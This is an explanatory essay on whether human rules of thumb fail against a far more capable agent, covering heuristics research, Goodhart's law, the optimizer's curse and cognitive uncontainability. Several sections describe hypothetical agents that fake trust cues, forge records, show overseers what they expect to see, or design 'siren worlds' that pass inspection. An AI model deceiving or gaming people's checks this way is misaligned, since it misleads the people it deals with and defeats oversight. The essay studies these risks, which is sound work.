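# Whether Human Heuristics Fail Against Superintelligent Agents

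## What is a heuristic, and what would count as its failing against a superintelligent agent?

A heuristic is a simple rule for judging or choosing that uses little information and little computation. Examples include buying the brand you have heard of and trusting the doctor with the confident manner. Such rules mostly serve people well, but people have only ever used them among other people of roughly comparable ability. Writers on AI safety have asked whether the rules would still work if the other party to a bargain or a conversation were a machine far more capable than any human. Any answer needs to define failure, because losing to a cleverer opponent is only one of several things "the rule fails" can mean.

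The modern study of heuristics goes back to the social scientist Herbert Simon, who in the 1950s objected to the decision-maker then standard in economic theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes this decision-maker as having complete information about his options, foreseeing every consequence and being able to solve whatever calculation picks out the best choice. Simon thought no organism could meet this standard, and chess was one of his examples. To play chess exactly by minimax, the procedure that assumes best play from both sides and reasons back from the end of the game, a player would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe. If exact calculation is impossible in chess, it surely is in ordinary life too. Simon proposed a standard he called bounded rationality, fitted to the information and computing power that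 creatures actually have in the environments where they live.

Simon's best-known heuristic is satisficing. A driver who satisfices decides what would be good enough, say a parking space within two minutes' walk, and takes the first space that meets the standard. She doesn't need to estimate probabilities or list every space in town. Simon at first regarded satisficing as second best, the behaviour of people who "have not the wits to maximize". The field's main dispute came to be whether simple rules are second best.

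### Two traditions and one rule

In *Judgment under uncertainty*, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) granted that heuristics are generally "quite useful" and then catalogued the "severe and systematic errors" that sometimes follow from them. For example, people judge distance partly by sharpness, since in any one scene the farther objects look more blurred. This habit makes people overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them on a very clear day. The errors are systematic because they run in a known direction, so anyone who knows the rule and the weather can predict the mistake.

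One of Kahneman and Tversky's experiments concerned base rates, or how common things are in a population. They gave people short personality sketches, which they said were drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. They told some participants that the group had 70 engineers and others that it had 30. People used these figures correctly when they had no sketch. But when they read about "Dick", a capable, well-liked 30-year-old man whose sketch gave no clue to his profession, participants ignored the base rate and put the chance that he was an engineer at one half, whichever figure they had heard.

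Critics have challenged results of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the neglect of base rates disappeared when Gerd Gigerenzer and two colleagues had participants draw the sketches blindly from an urn, so that they could see the sampling was random. The same entry reports a similar reversal for the "Linda problem", in which people read about a politically active former student and judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Rewording the question to ask about frequencies cut the error from 77% of participants to 27%. Erik Larson, a critic of claims about machine intelligence, argues in Mind Matters' *Why Humans Aren’t That Biased, and Machines Aren’t That Smart* that people take the description of Linda as a story whose details must be there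 for a reason. He adds that believers in superintelligence use the bias literature to make human judgement look feeble. His piece is a polemic, and the psychology does not support his sweeping claims about what machines cannot do. Still, it seems fair to say that finding many biases in the laboratory does not yet show how to beat people.

Gigerenzer went on to lead the rival tradition. In *Heuristic decision making*, Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011) define heuristics as efficient mental processes, conscious or unconscious, that ignore part of the information. They hold that only evidence can settle how well such processes do in an uncertain world. The tradition's guiding idea is ecological rationality, the view that a heuristic is good or bad only relative to an environment. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2021) write in *Studies in Ecological Rationality* that simple heuristics are not "per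 se rational or irrational".

Ignoring information can improve predictions. A rule learned from a few examples can go wrong through bias, a consistent error in one direction, or through variance, which is sensitivity to the particular examples used. A rule with many adjustable weights has less bias than a simple rule but more variance, because in fitting the weights the learner mistakes chance features of the examples for patterns. When data are scarce, the simple rule can therefore have the smaller total error. The review *Homo Heuristicus* concludes that "a biased mind can handle uncertainty more efficiently" than an unbiased one. In tests on many data sets, simple rules that count the favourable signs, or that decide on the single best one, have predicted better than linear regression when training samples were small. But other researchers found that standard machine-learning methods,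 which the early tests had left out, did as well as the best known of these rules.

The two traditions can describe the same behaviour very differently, as with people's habit of treating familiar things as bigger or more common. Asked whether Detroit or Milwaukee has more people, a person who has heard only of Detroit says Detroit. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (2011) state the rule in *The recognition heuristic*: if you recognise one of two objects and not the other, infer that the one you recognise has the higher value. Recognition is the cue, the observable sign on which the rule relies. In Goldstein's early studies, about 60% of American students answered the Detroit question correctly, compared with 90% of a similar German group, who knew less about American cities. A BBC radio programme later asked its listeners the same question, without tight controls, and 65% in New York and 82% in London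 answered correctly.

Tversky and Kahneman would probably call this habit availability, which *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes as judging how frequent or plausible something is by the instances that come to mind. The standard example is a traveller who sees a crashed airliner on the news and overestimates the danger of flying. Recognising a name is not quite the same process as recalling an instance, and Gigerenzer and Goldstein complain that "availability" is a vague label where a precise model is needed. Still, both habits use ease of memory as a guide to the world. Tversky and Kahneman study the predictable errors that result, while Gigerenzer and Goldstein study the conditions under which such judgments are accurate.

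Gigerenzer and Goldstein also say that the rule should work when the recognised object is the larger in well over half of the relevant pairs and the pair in question is fairly sampled from them. When they put the Detroit question to audiences outside the United States, some people answered "Milwaukee" without ever having heard of it, because they suspected a trick. They were wrong, but their suspicion was sensible, because a rule's good record on ordinary questions gives no assurance that it will work on one chosen to mislead. So even researchers with a more favourable view of heuristics do not promise that they will work when an adversary chooses the cases.

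### The other party

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence in *Superintelligence* (2014) as any intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest. The definition doesn't require goals, so a machine that only answered questions could meet it. A superintelligent *agent* also pursues goals, so it might have reason to prefer that a person choose one thing over another. No such agent exists as of October 2026. Programs that beat every human at chess or Go do not meet the definition, because it requires superiority in nearly all domains. Any claim about how people would fare against a superintelligent agent therefore rests either on a proof that holds for every possible opponent or on extrapolation from weaker systems.

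The definition does not require perfect rationality either. All information processing uses energy, so all reasoning has physical limits, and Simon's count of chess positions makes exhaustive search impractical for machines as well as people. A superintelligent agent would presumably use heuristics of its own. A short forum post, *Biased AI heuistics*, suggests that these might differ from human ones. It argues that people understand human biases fairly well and can reason about idealised agents, but might be unable to predict a very capable system with strange biases that varied by subject. A commenter replied that heuristics are designed to take less computation than ideal behaviour, which might make such a system easier for outsiders to predict. Settling this would require knowing how the system works. Either way, the relevant contest is between simple rules and much better rules backed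 by far more computation, rather than between simple rules and an all-knowing opponent.

### Three kinds of failure

A woman who runs a small company might manage its money by following the adviser whose past advice was good, which is a sensible rule. An agent that knows she does this could give her excellent advice for a year so that she trusts it when a large sum is at stake. This is exploitation because the agent uses the rule itself, and would need a different trick for someone with a different rule.

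She might also assume that no competitor can copy her product in less than two years, since none ever has. The agent copies it in a week. She has misjudged what it can do because she based her estimate on human competitors. The agent has not deceived her and may know nothing about how she thinks. Misjudgement can also make her too sceptical, so that she turns down a genuine offer because it sounds impossible.

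Or she may correctly refuse a bad offer, and the agent may get the money anyway, by breaking into the company's account or by force. Her rule gave the right answer, but the outcome did not depend on her answer.

Real cases could mix these. An agent might forge ten years of invoices because it expects her to reason that no forger would go to such trouble. In that case it would exploit a rule through her misjudgement. The distinctions still matter because different evidence applies to each. Researchers can test exploitation now, using existing machines and games with known payoffs. They can study misjudgement only indirectly, by examining how well people predict the abilities of existing systems. A theft that succeeds after a sound refusal is not evidence against the heuristic.

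### Exploitation, measured

Here, exploiting someone means using knowledge of how they decide to make them do worse than they could have guaranteed themselves. The guaranteed value is the best average result a player can secure whatever the opponent does. A children's game called matching pennies is enough to show how to calculate both the guaranteed value and the loss from exploitation.

One player, the hider, secretly sets a coin to heads or tails, and the other guesses. A correct guess wins the guesser 1 from the hider, and a wrong guess costs the guesser 1. Suppose the hider has a mild fondness for heads and plays it 60% of the time. A guesser who always says heads wins 1 in 60% of rounds and loses 1 in the other 40%, so the hider loses 0.2 a round on average, or about 200 over a thousand rounds. In general, if the hider plays heads with probability *p* and the guesser says heads with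 probability *q*, the guesser's average gain is

(2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1).

At *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 1, this comes to 0.2. If the hider flips a fair coin instead, *p* is 0.5 and the first bracket is zero, so the product is zero for every *q* and she loses nothing on average to any opponent. Every other value of *p* does worse against a guesser who knows it, so the hider's guaranteed value is 0. When she chooses heads with probability 0.6, a guesser who knows this can push her average result 0.2 below that value.

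By the same formula, the 60% habit earns the hider an average of 0.2 a round against a guesser who always says tails. A habit is a weakness only when the opponent's play exploits it, and knowing about the habit lets an opponent choose play that does.

Thinking harder protects the hider only if she out-thinks the guesser. If she expects the guesser to say heads and switches to tails, a guesser who foresees the switch says tails too. Game theorists model such reasoning as a series of levels, with each player responding to an opponent one level below (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it under the name "level-k thinking"). The player who correctly sees one level further wins, which favors a superior mind. Letting the coin choose protects the hider because it leaves no reasoning for the guesser to foresee.

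The hider must use a real coin, or something equally unpredictable, because people expect chance to alternate more than it does. Tversky and Kahneman found that people think a sequence such as heads-tails-heads-tails-tails-heads is more likely than three heads followed by three tails, though the two are equally likely. Suppose a hider who makes up her sequence in her head therefore switches faces 60% of the time. Heads and tails would come out even overall, but a guesser who always named the opposite of the last face would still win an average of 0.2 a round. The flip must also stay hidden, because an opponent who can see the coin, or work out how it will land, is no longer playing this game. Under these conditions, the result is proven for an opponent of any intelligence, though how far such guarantees extend to richer games is a harder question.

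A person can end up worse off than the agent without being exploited. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts the split or refuses it, in which case both get nothing. The responder's guaranteed value is zero, since the proposer may offer her nothing. If he offers 10 out of 100 and she accepts, he gets nine times as much as she does, but she still gets 10 more than her guaranteed value. In experiments, people often refuse offers of 30% or less. Refusing costs them money in that round, but it leaves them with zero, which is no less than their guaranteed value. A proposer who knew about this habit would have reason to offer more, so following a predictable rule can benefit the responder.

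Conversely, a person can be exploited and still gain more than the exploiter. An investor could earn a guaranteed 3% on her savings, but an adviser who knows that she follows confident forecasts talks her into a fund that returns 1%, and he collects a fee of 0.5%. Her gain for the year is still larger than his.

A strong chess program beats people by playing well against everybody, without modeling the particular opponent, and the loser's rules of thumb fail because they don't account for what the program can do. In principle, chess has a result each player can guarantee with perfect play, but nobody has calculated it, and outside games it is often unclear what a person could have guaranteed. The standard is clear when a person can refuse and keep what they have, but not when the other side can take things without asking, because refusing then guarantees less.

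## Why might rules that serve people well mislead them when a smarter agent chooses what they see?

The main argument that a smarter agent could exploit people through their heuristics is that heuristics depend on how the things people see usually come about, and the agent could change that. For example, a lender can treat a detailed business plan as a fair sign of a sound business because people who have thought a business through are more likely to write detailed plans. An agent with its own aims could write the plans or choose which ones she sees, and it would supply the detail whether or not the business was sound. The more plans it could search through, the more it would find that look good but are bad. The lender would keep trusting detail until she learned otherwise from her losses, and by then the agent could have switched to exploiting another cue.

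This assumes that the agent has a motive for misleading her, since an agent that shared her aims would search on her behalf. It also assumes that the agent has a way to put plans in front of her, enough computation or experience to find plans that she will accept but shouldn't, and a good enough model of her to recognise those plans. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes how an agent with such a model could guess which results its operators expect to see and arrange to show them those. A superintelligent agent would presumably have the computation or experience and could probably build the model, but its definition doesn't include a hostile motive or a way to show her plans.

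### What faking does to a cue

Suppose that half of the offers a lender receives are honest, and that a detailed plan comes with 80% of the honest offers and 20% of the dishonest ones. Out of 100 honest and 100 dishonest offers, 80 and 20 have the cue, so an offer with a plan is honest 80% of the time. Now an agent takes over the dishonest offers and attaches a plan to every one. The lender sees 80 honest offers with plans and 100 dishonest ones, so an offer with a plan is honest only 80 times in 180, or 44%. In general, if a share *p* of offers is honest, and the cue appears on a share *a* of honest offers and a share *b* of dishonest ones, the chance that an offer with the cue is honest is

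*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose an honest offer earns the lender 1, a dishonest one costs her 2 and refusing leaves her at 0. If she accepts every offer with a plan, each one used to earn her 0.4 on average but now costs her 0.67. The agent has exploited her, since she would have had 0 by refusing everything. The agent could do more damage by sending more offers. If nine in ten offers are dishonest and all the dishonest ones have plans, only 8% of offers with plans are honest.

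Checking more cues may not help. Suppose she requires three independent cues, each with the same 80% and 20% rates. In ordinary conditions, 98% of offers with all three are honest. If the agent fakes all three on every dishonest offer, only 34% are. That is lower than with one cue, because the extra checks now reject only honest offers, yet she is more confident in the offers that pass.

A lender who knew what the agent was doing could reverse her rule, since any offer without a plan would be honest. An agent that expected this would attach plans to exactly 80% of its offers, so that she could learn nothing from whether an offer had a plan. Faking can therefore make a cue useless, but unless she keeps using the old rule, it can't make her do worse than she would by ignoring the cue.

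How long she keeps accepting offers depends on feedback. If she soon learns how each accepted offer turned out, about ten outcomes are enough, on average, to favour the 44% figure over the 80% one by odds of twenty to one, which limits her loss to about 7. To gain more, the agent would need outcomes that take years to appear, a new cue or a new victim each time, or a single stake so large that learning from it would come too late. Arbital also raises the possibility that an agent's abilities might grow faster than people can learn about them and respond. That is a conjecture about future systems, but slow feedback is already normal for loans, medicines and public policy.

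### Goodhart's law

Economists and administrators knew versions of this problem before anyone applied it to AI. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people rely on them to control what happens. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this happens. In each, someone pursues a goal through a proxy, something they can observe that usually goes along with the goal. When a person uses a heuristic, the cue they rely on is the proxy.

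In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, so selecting for a high proxy value also selects for a high error. For example, height helps in basketball, but the tallest player is not the best one.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which the proxy proved reliable. A wind gauge may be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low in a storm that exceeds its design limits. A rule about detail that lenders learned from plans written by people might fail in the same way on a ten-thousand-page plan.

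Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the proxy, or on whatever connects it to the goal. For example, a teacher can raise grades by altering them, without students learning any more. Leo Gao and colleagues give an example from language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers take more words, but selecting for length then produces long answers that are no more informative.

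Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with different aims, who can cause or worsen any of the other failures. The usual illustration is a story from colonial India, possibly apocryphal, in which the British paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding them. But the agent may not need to respond to a reward or change the proxy. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, a person selects on a score that equals her goal plus an error *X*. The agent knows this and first narrows the cases to those in which its own goal multiplied by *X* is large. Its goal may have been unrelated to *X* across all cases, but among those that remain, large errors go along with good results for the agent. When the person picks the highest score, she partly selects for a large error and so serves the agent's goal. An adviser could do this by recommending only funds with both flattering charts and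 high fees.

Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiments to capture adversarial Goodhart, because the models they used in 2022 were not capable of it. They advised caution in extrapolating the results to systems that are capable of it.

### What selection does when nobody cheats

Even with no adversary, a person who picks the best-looking option should expect some disappointment. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, proved that this happens even when the estimates are right on average, because the option that looks best is likely to be one that was overestimated. If three options are all truly worth 0 and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, all of it error. With thirty such options, the average is about 2. The disappointment shrinks when the options really differ, because the option with the highest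 estimate is then often the one with the highest true value. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a simulation error in the original paper, which had reported an expected disappointment of 0.22 when true values are one unit apart. The corrected figure is 0.54.

A disappointed person may still have chosen well. Suppose each option's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of a million draws from the original curve averages about 4.9, by the approximations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, so the best-scoring of a million options scores about 6.9. Value and error contribute equally on average, so about 3.4 of this is true value and the rest is error. The best-scoring of ten options scores only about 2.2, with a true value of about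 1.1. Searching a million options instead of ten therefore roughly triples both the overestimate and the true value the person gets.

The gains from searching more options also shrink quickly. Going from a million options to ten billion raises the winner's true value by only about 1.1. So if an agent only searches harder for options that score well, and the errors behave like this, people benefit from the search and their only mistake is expecting too much.

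Smith and Winkler's remedy for the disappointment is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation using Bayes' rule, which in the example means halving every score. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the correction changes what the person expects but not her choice. If some are noisier than others, it can change her choice too. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins. One has an accurate label of 50, and the other nine have labels that may be off by as much as 19 in either direction. The highest of those nine labels is 60, but all nine boxes contain 45 coins, so anyone who trusts the labels gets 45 coins instead of 50.

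Other readers asked where the prior is supposed to come from. Abram Demski had once claimed that Bayesian methods defeat regressional Goodhart, but he concluded in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that they do not fully defeat even this form. The problem is worse against an adversary, because the correction requires knowing how large the errors tend to be, and the adversary may control their size.

### When more search makes things worse

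The reassuring result depends on the bell curve, where very large errors are so rare that a very high score almost always includes some true value. Suppose instead that the chance of an error larger than *x* is 1/*x*², for any *x* above 1. Errors above 10 then occur once in a hundred options, and errors above 1,000 once in a million. The best-scoring of 100 options has an average true value of about 0.3. With a million options, the top score is about 1,800, nearly all of it error, and the average true value of the top option falls below 0.01.

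Distributions like this one have heavy tails, so extreme values are much less rare than on a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers errors that are independent of true value and have sufficiently heavier tails. It proves that as the required score rises without limit, the expected true value of the options that reach it approaches the average for all options. "Catastrophic" may suggest something worse, since the person ends up no worse off, on average, than if she had chosen at random. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), selection stays useful when true values have the heavier tail. It is unclear which case describes human errors of judgement, and the answer probably differs between buying a car and judging a plan for a whole economy.

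Choosing the option with the highest estimate can do worse than choosing at random only if the errors in the estimates are related to the true values. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) reports that this dependence does not change the nature of the effect when the errors and the true values both have light tails, but that is not a general assurance. In a simulation in *Visual demonstration of Optimizer's curse*, estimates are much noisier in some regions than in others. As the search widens, it picks more points from the noisy regions and eventually does worse than picking at random. Real proposals might well behave like this, since the most ambitious ones tend to be the hardest to judge.

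An agent with opposed aims can do harm without heavy tails or forgery. In the example with two bell curves, the lender might satisfice by accepting any plan that scores at least 2, where refusing is worth 0. This is a good rule for plans drawn at random, since about 8% pass and those are worth 1.3 on average. But if an agent searches a million plans, knowing both what each is worth and how she would score it, it can show her the worst one that passes, which is worth about −1.9. The agent has falsified nothing, and she has scored the plan as she always does. If she raises her standard to 5, the worst passing plan among the million is worth about 0.7, which is still better than refusing. But an agent that can search ten billion plans will find one that scores at least 5 and is worth about −0.9.

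In this example, the lender's safety depends on how many plans the agent can search, which she doesn't know. It depends as much on how well the agent can predict her judgments, because otherwise the agent couldn't tell which bad plans she would accept. Experiments with systems trained to steer people's choices give some idea of how well machines can learn this. If the agent can also deliberately cause errors in her judgment, it hardly needs to search. It can add ten points of polish to a plan worth −3, and that plan will outscore the best of a million honest ones.

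Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, applied this reasoning to an extreme case in a thought experiment. People have confined a hostile superintelligent AI so that it can only propose future worlds for them to inspect. If they approve a world, it comes about exactly as designed. The AI could still design what Armstrong called a siren world, which hides enormous suffering but passes every check they know how to make, because a world contains far more than any inspection can cover.

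Armstrong then removed the AI from the argument. Some possible worlds are terrible but would pass inspection, so an unlimited search for the best-scoring world might find one even without a hostile designer. He thought the search was more likely to find a "marketing world", in which everything serves to impress the inspector. The search takes only the top-scoring world, and a world that puts all its resources into looking good will probably outscore one that puts most of them into being good. This is likely even if good worlds that look good outnumber bad worlds that look good, which is plausible because good worlds contain nothing that needs hiding.

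Armstrong proposed searching less. People could accept the first satisfactory world they find, or choose among the roughly 33 million worlds that 25 yes-or-no decisions can produce. If satisfactory worlds are rare and siren worlds much rarer, a limited search can find a satisfactory world without encountering a siren world. Armstrong added that none of the 25 decisions may introduce an AI that is trying to pass the inspection. The lender's example shows why this condition matters, since the same satisficing rule earns her 1.3 when the plan comes from chance and loses her 1.9 when it comes from the agent. The argument is weaker for small decisions. A lender can check most of what is relevant to a six-month loan on a van, so an agent can hide little from her.

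### Cues that cost something to fake

A common reply to the whole argument is that some cues are expensive to fake and so keep their value. A cue separates honest from dishonest offers when the benefit of being believed is more than the cue costs an honest party but less than it costs a dishonest one. Suppose being believed is worth 10, and a certificate costs an honest firm 2 and a dishonest one 15. Only honest firms will get the certificate, even if everyone knows how the lender decides, so she can rely on it without having to outthink anyone.

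A capable agent could make cues less reliable by faking them more easily than people can. Many cues, such as a detailed plan or ten years of consistent invoices, are hard for people to produce because they take time, skill or patience. If the agent can produce for 1 what costs a human forger 15, the cue no longer separates honest borrowers from dishonest ones. The agent could also pursue a gain large enough to justify spending 15 or behaving honestly for years, or reuse one expensive forgery on thousands of lenders.

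The cues most likely to stay reliable are those that even a very capable agent cannot fake, or would lose money by faking. No agent can produce a valid proof of a false statement, and a simple program can check a formal proof line by line. The lender still has to make sure that the statement proved is the one she cares about. A deposit that the borrower forfeits on default deters a dishonest agent of any ability if it exceeds everything the agent could gain by cheating, and if somebody else holds the money and can tell when a default has occurred. An agent that could break into the account, or persuade the holder that there had been no default, would get its deposit back.

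## Can people judge in advance what a much smarter agent could do?

A lender who relies on a deposit has to judge whether the borrower could break into the account that holds it. With human borrowers, she can use banks' long records of theft and fraud. She has no such record for a superintelligent agent. If she misjudges what the agent can do, she could lose money or turn down good loans.

In *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do. His example is a novice playing a strong chess program. She can't imagine every move it might make, but she knows it won't knock over the board, so the program is uncontainable for her only in chess.

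### Knowing the result without the moves

An agent is often uncontainable because it is smarter than the observer. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean unpredictability, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a character whose intelligence was raised above the human level. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him, "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

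The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of its moves could have played as well as it did by making those moves. So when its programmers built a program that played better than they did, they gave up the ability to predict its play. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play. A reader of the entry objected that a person could predict every move by working through the program's calculations on paper. That is true in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. At one position a minute, a person would need about 380 years to repeat one second of its work.

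*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a short proof that people can't accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. If they could, they could make the same decisions and would be as smart as it is, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. At most, this rules out predicting all of its decisions. Even a beginner can foresee that Kasparov will take an undefended queen, and Yampolskiy grants that people can still predict better than chance. The proof also doesn't show how little people might know about the results of the decisions, which usually matter more than the decisions themselves.

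A less capable agent can surprise people by searching where they don't look, so unpredictable moves are not in themselves a sign of ability. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities an observer would assign to Deep Blue's moves in the same position. The observer makes the same forecast of the next move for both players, but she should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

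A simplified game shows how this is possible. Suppose that in each of ten positions, two moves look equally good to the observer, but one of them loses. She gives each move a 50% chance. RandomBlue in effect flips a coin, so it survives all ten positions in only one game out of 1,024. Deep Blue always avoids the losing move, so it survives every game. Her 50% is RandomBlue's actual chance of choosing each move, but she assigns it to Deep Blue's moves only because she can't tell which one loses. She should also react differently to surprises, because an odd move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while an odd move by Deep Blue probably has a merit she missed.

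It can therefore be reasonable to feel sure of a result without knowing how it will come about. In Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city she doesn't know. She can't predict a single turn, but she can predict that they will arrive if she knows that her friend wants her to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the city. A commenter replied that none of this is mysterious, because a thermostat set to 20°C allows the same kind of prediction. We can predict that the room will be at 20°C without knowing when the heating will come on. Such predictions fail when the heater is too weak, as when the windows are open in a hard frost and the room will be cold whatever the setting.

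So to predict the result, people need to know how the agent's abilities compare with the obstacles, and this usually takes a track record. Kasparov won his first match against Deep Blue in 1996 by 4–2, as a reader of Arbital's *Deep Blue* points out. The machine already calculated far more than any human, and anyone who was sure it would win for that reason would have been wrong. It won the rematch by only 3.5–2.5, according to the lecture slides *Chess and Informatics*.

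### The air conditioner

A chess novice at least knows the rules, but a much smarter agent may use facts that its observer doesn't know. Yudkowsky calls such an agent *strongly* uncontainable when the observer wouldn't recognise its strategy as a good one even if she saw it in advance.

His example is a person of the 10th century (the 11th in some versions) who has to guess how people of the 20th century might cool a house. She understands the problem and may have clever ideas, such as building somewhere cooler or leading a stream through the living room. She won't think of an air conditioner, and quickness or imagination wouldn't help her much, because she doesn't know how pressure affects temperature or that electricity can do work. An air conditioner uses an electric motor to compress a vapour, which heats it. The vapour releases that heat outdoors, then expands and becomes colder than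 the room. Even if she drew the exact blueprint by accident, she would have no reason to expect more from it than from any other box of pipes. To see its value, she would need someone to explain the missing facts or switch the machine on.

Strong uncontainability is thus a claim about what people can judge in advance. Seeing the air conditioner work would convince her within minutes. This helps somewhat when people can test an agent's proposal on a small scale first, but it doesn't help a lender who first sees the method work when the money is stolen.

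Arbital gives the example of people in the 10th century trying to set an upper limit on 20th-century technology. They would surely have set it too low in many areas and too high in some, since alchemists hoped to make gold from other metals by chemical means, which is impossible. The example doesn't isolate the effect of intelligence, because people in the 20th century had much the same brains as people in the 10th and owed their advantage to centuries of experiment and shared knowledge. It could be alarming that such a large gap opened up between people of similar intelligence. But because the advantage came from knowledge, a smarter agent would also have to discover new facts before it could use them, and thinking alone might not be enough.

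### "I cannot see how it would do it"

People who doubt that an agent could do something often give the reason that they can't see how. This is a heuristic, and its value depends on how likely they would be to see a way if there were one. Suppose a woman thinks it equally likely that a way exists and that none does. She looks for one and fails. If she would have found an existing way with probability *s*, the chance that one exists falls from a half to

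(1 − *s*) / (2 − *s*).

A locksmith looking over a garden shed might have *s* = 0.95, so her failure to find a way in cuts the chance that one exists to about 5%. Someone with *s* = 0.1, looking over a bank's computer network, should still put that chance at 47%. When a strategy depends on facts that a person doesn't know, *s* is close to zero and she learns almost nothing from failing to find it. But her failure doesn't raise the chance above a half. The air conditioner example is a reason not to take comfort from failing to see a way, but people go too far when they treat that failure as a reason to expect one. They have to base their starting estimate on something else, such as the record of similar problems.

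People may also rely on availability, judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. *Not Built to Think About AI*, a chapter of an e-book about machine superintelligence, describes a 1978 study in which people judged accidents to cause about as many deaths as disease, though disease caused sixteen times as many. Accidents are more vivid, so they are easier to recall. The only examples of superhuman AI that anyone can remember are fictional, and the human heroes usually win in films, so the chapter concludes that people will underestimate the danger. But the same films make an AI uprising easy to picture, which by the same reasoning should make it seem more likely than it is.

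The chapter's use of another bias has a similar problem. People tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen, and to underestimate the chance that at least one of several will. An agent with ten independent ways into a bank, each with a 5% chance of working, has about a 40% chance of getting in, which is probably higher than most people would guess. But a detailed story of how an agent takes over in five steps, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, has only about a 33% chance of happening. The bias can therefore make people too calm or too frightened, depending on how someone describes the danger.

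Some people reject whatever sounds absurd. This works well for everyday claims, since most absurd-sounding ones are false. But how absurd a claim sounds depends mainly on how unfamiliar it is, and an accurate description of the 20th century would have sounded absurd in the 10th.

Many classic results in psychology have failed to replicate, but some of these biases that could affect the developers of an AI system have a good deal of evidence behind them. In 1996, Presson and Benassi pooled 53 experiments on the illusion of control, people's tendency to expect more personal success than the odds justify. In 1989, Bornstein pooled 208 experiments on mere exposure, people's tendency to like things more as they become familiar, and found the effect "robust and reliable". Developers who had worked with a system for months might therefore trust it partly because they were used to it. Pooling can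 overstate an effect, however, if failed experiments stayed unpublished.

Registered Reports avoid this problem because the journal accepts a study's plan before anyone knows the results. One such report, *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, repeated several of Tversky and Kahneman's problems. It confirmed that people are less willing to buy a theatre ticket after losing a ticket (77%) than after losing $10 in cash (90%), although the effect was small. It did not confirm that people will go further out of their way to save $5 on a cheap item than on an expensive one. The ticket result shows that past losses affect later choices, but not that developers would keep spending on a dangerous design because they had already spent so much. In the ticket problem, the loss made people less willing to spend. Reviews of software projects are more relevant, because they document teams sticking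 with failed approaches.

People's probabilities seem to depend on how a question divides up the possibilities, though the evidence for this is more mixed. Someone who considers four ways for an agent to escape, plus "some other way", might give that last option about a fifth of the total probability, however many ways it covers. This effect would matter whenever people list what an agent might do. But *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* notes that other researchers repeated one of the earlier studies, with bowls of sweets, and found no such effect.

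None of these experiments had people judge a mind smarter than their own. They give reason to distrust untrained intuition about a superintelligent agent, but not to think that intuition errs in a particular direction.

### Bounding one domain at a time

People have much better grounds for judging a smarter agent's abilities in some domains than in others. Arbital calls a domain rich if additional computing power keeps producing better solutions. Tic-tac-toe isn't rich, because people can explore it completely, and even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategy. Guessing a long random password isn't rich either, because all wrong guesses look equally bad and give a clever guesser no hints that a stupid one would miss.

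Yampolskiy quotes arguments on both sides of the question whether advanced agents would be strongly uncontainable. One argument that they would be is that human psychology is complicated and partly unknown, and the ways people have already found to exploit it were often surprising. Another is the historical argument from the 10th century, that there is no obvious reason why the present generation should be the first to know the true laws of the universe.

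People can judge some limits in advance in domains they understand well. Chemists have measured the rules of chemistry precisely and know how they arise from the behaviour of molecules, so even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. This limit applies only to chemical methods, since physicists have made tiny amounts of gold from lead in a particle accelerator. The Fermi paradox also provides weak evidence that faster-than-light travel is impossible. Nobody has seen any sign of alien civilisations, although the universe has had room and time for many. This would be harder to explain if such travel were possible, because some advanced civilisation should have arrived by now. That evidence has no bearing on more ordinary abilities, such as persuading a bank clerk to transfer money.

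Some limits hold for any intelligence. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of a pinball, whose path nobody could predict beyond 12 bounces even after measuring its position to within the width of an atom. But *From AGI to ASI* (2026) warns that known limits do not easily settle whether a superintelligence could do particular things, such as curing ageing or simulating a whole human brain. Limits on computation, for instance, often concern the worst case, and approximate solutions often work well with far less computing power.

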